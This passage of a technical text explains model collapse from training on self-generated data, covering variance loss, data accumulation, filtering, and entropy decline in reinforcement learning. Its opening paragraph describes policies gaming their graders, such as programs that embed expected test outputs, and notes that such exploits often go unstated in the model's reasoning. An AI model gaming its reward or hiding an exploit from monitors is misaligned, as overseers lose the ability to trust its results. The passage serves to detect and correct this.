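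Rollouts often show how a policy is exploiting its grader. Programs may contain the expected test outputs, answers to unrelated prompts may share a phrase, or responses may become much longer or, as with the silent teacher, disappear. The model's reasoning can also reveal the exploit, but MIRI cites a finding by Thaman that only 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A monitor therefore has to check the model's actions too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

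Once a trainer finds that the policy is exploiting the grader, fixing the grader may not be enough. The policy already produces the exploit often and may rarely produce anything else, so it is safer to resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common.

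## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs

When a language model trains on answers it wrote itself, its mistakes can become training targets. If it answers 2 + 3 × 4 with 20, a version trained on that answer learns the mistake. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert supplies the labels, even though the learner's actions determine the states. Self-training methods such as STaR reduce the risk by checking answers before training on them. Without a good check, each new version can learn the previous version's errors and add new ones.

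### How repeated sampling loses variety

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term *model collapse* for the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations can end up with very little variety. A normal distribution is the simplest example:

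1. Draw $M$ samples from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood. Its mean is the sample mean, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean.
3. Draw $M$ new samples from the fitted distribution and repeat.

The samples' average squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$. But the sample mean is itself off by $\sigma^2/M$ in average squared distance, and it always lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. The fitted variance is therefore too small on average:

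$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)$$

After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/M)^k$. With $M=100$ and $k=100$, this is $0.99^{100}\sigma^2$, or about 37 percent of the original variance. The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean. Eventually the model repeats a single number, which is determined by chance.

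Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero after correcting the bias in its estimate. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance stays constant under the same correction. Both can be true because a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. In a typical run of 100 rounds with $M=100$, the variance falls to about 36 percent of its starting value with the correction and 13 percent without it.

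Suresh and colleagues also calculated how quickly a model forgets words. If each generation learns word frequencies from the previous generation's text, a word that occurred $\lambda$ times in the original text survives $k$ rounds with a probability of about $1-e^{-\lambda g_k}$, where $g_k$ lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$:

| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
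|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |

Once a word fails to appear in one generation's text, no later generation can recover it.

### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. From each 64-token block of the articles, the trained model generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

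Training on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Penalizing repetition made later models worse.

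The models generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the loss of variety. Beam search selects highly probable continuations, so it leaves out unusual ones even when the model has learned them.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), the main objection is that these experiments discard old data each round. The paper compares this with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. For linear regression, the error after $n$ rounds is a constant multiplied by

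$$n\ \text{ if new data replace old,}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \text{ if data accumulate}$$

The data added in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total at that point, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a control that replaces all old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each round to match. Its error grows like the logarithm of $n$:

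| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, showed the same pattern. Loss on held-out stories rose with replacement, rose more slowly with the growing dataset, and stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation was less effective for a model that generates faces, whose error still rose slowly and whose images lost details such as glasses.

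*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It shows that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In the paper's simplest case, where synthetic data make up a fixed share $p$ of an unlimited dataset, the remaining error is $p^2$ times what it would be with synthetic data alone. A 10 percent share leaves 1 percent of the synthetic-only error, and a 1 percent share leaves 0.01 percent, so a model may still be very good when it stops improving.

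Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data no longer helps. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely for models pretrained on the web, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained, but they do expect some rare data to be lost. Their argument is less reassuring for someone fine-tuning a model on its own answers, who can easily generate a new dataset each round and discard the old one.

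*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that output comes from a stable source. SFT on a fixed teacher's answers is therefore much safer than a loop in which the teacher changes with the student.

Accumulation limits the damage but adds no new information about the real distribution. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, therefore studied training on a fresh batch of real data each round, mixed with samples from the previous model. Suppose the two batches are equal in size and the task is to estimate a mean. If real data get weight $w$, the long-run error relative to using only the current real batch is

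$$\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}$$

Weighting real and synthetic data equally gives an error of 0.67. The best weight on real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the error there is also 0.62. When real data get less than one third of the weight, adding synthetic data increases the error, which reaches 4.3 at a weight of 0.1. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) likewise found that real data should get at least half of the weight in every regression setting it studied. These results assume unfiltered synthetic data.

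### What filtering changes

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a filter has to be. In their theory, a model assigns one of two labels to each example and is wrong with probability $p$. The filter keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on what remains becomes perfect if

$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

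and otherwise learns the opposite of the truth. If the filter keeps 75 percent of correct labels and 25 percent of wrong ones, $p_\star$ is 0.75. A generator that is wrong 60 percent of the time is then good enough, because 100 of its labels leave 30 correct and 15 wrong ones after filtering. The condition amounts to correct labels being in the majority. It depends on the filter's errors being independent, so it does not cover a generator that has found a trick the filter always accepts.

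Feng and colleagues tested this with a network trained on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were within 1 percent of the correct ones 20 percent of the time. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, the best candidate was that accurate 60 percent of the time, but the candidate to which the network assigned the highest probability was no better than its original answer.

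A new network trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the network that generated them. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network also beat the generator when the filter kept every accurate answer and about half of the inaccurate ones, even though roughly two thirds of the remaining answers were inaccurate.

In a second experiment, a Llama-2 model wrote summaries of news articles. Training on the 12.5 percent that best matched human summaries produced a better model than training on the full human-written dataset. But this filter needed the human summaries, so it saved no human work. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when used to filter Llama-2's summaries, it did about as well as random selection. Llama-2 filtered its own summaries better, perhaps because it favored articles that were easy to learn from. A trainer should therefore measure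 a filter's $\phi$ and $\psi$ directly rather than infer them from how well the filter model writes.

Later work found limits to what filtering can do over many rounds. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a constant number of reward-filtered samples per round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the number each round gave steadier gains. This may be because growing samples preserve variance. For the normal distribution, if $M$ starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent of the original. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that the benefit also depends on the filter's bias and selectivity. A biased filter can remove the same kind of good answer every round, and a larger sample does not correct that.

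### Loss of variety in reinforcement learning

A verifier keeps many wrong answers from spreading, but reinforcement learning can still reduce the variety of correct ones. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 40 percent of the time and with a diagram 20 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, its average reward is 0.6. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on each option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Algebra gets a push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the diagram gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Training therefore increases algebra's lead, even though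 both methods earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency to settle on a few of many equally good solutions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which point it had largely stopped exploring. If these figures use natural logarithms, the agent went from choosing among the equivalent of 1.21 equally likely tokens to 1.07. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show that many common algorithms reduce entropy during training, and that numerical precision affects how much. They control entropy by adjusting the advantages or the clipping limits. Models trained this way performed better and could still learn well in new environments.

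An older remedy adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed bonus is not enough and describes another method, which rewards answers the model has rarely given. Entropy bonuses can also make training unstable, according to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026).

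A model that has learned something useful should be more certain, so falling entropy is not always a problem. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore intervenes only when entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising. It returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

### Keeping demonstrations and watching rare cases

The safest default is to include all the original demonstrations in every round. With about equal amounts of real and unfiltered synthetic data, giving the real data around 60 percent of the weight is a reasonable start. The theory behind that figure assumes new real data each round, so a trainer who reuses the same demonstrations should also watch for overfitting. Keeping 10 percent of the original data worked fairly well for Shumailov and colleagues over nine generations, but *Preventing Model Collapse*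 (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data do not stop collapse. It is reasonable to use more synthetic data when a reliable verifier is available.

The trainer can check a few hundred outputs by hand and calculate $\phi$, $\psi$ and $p_\star$ before filtering a full dataset. A filter that keeps the text to which a model assigns the highest probability tends to remove unusual answers, including correct ones. Setting a minimum number of examples for each kind of task keeps rare kinds in the data.

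Average scores give little warning of collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) points to research in which collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of shrinking everything evenly. Suppose rare cases make up 2 percent of a test and accuracy on them falls from 60 to 30 percent. The overall score drops by only 0.6 points. A separate test of 400 rare cases, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, would show the drop clearly. Several measures together give a better picture:

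| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss on rare human-made examples | It gets worse while the average holds steady | Rare cases nobody thought to include |
| Number of different methods among correct solutions | It falls from round to round | Methods the model had already lost |
| Pass@k for large $k$ | It falls while single-attempt accuracy rises | Loss of one method when another still works |
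| Token entropy | It keeps falling after reward levels off | A model that varies its wording but not its method |

Comparing outputs across training rounds requires the same prompts and sampling settings each time, as in *SIGMA* (2026), because a lower sampling temperature alone makes outputs look less varied. *SIGMA* also compares restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the latest one. If only the continued model gets worse, the cause is changes accumulating in its weights, and restarting may be enough to fix it. If both get worse, the data have lost variety, and the trainer needs to bring back the original demonstrations or collect new ones for the missing cases.
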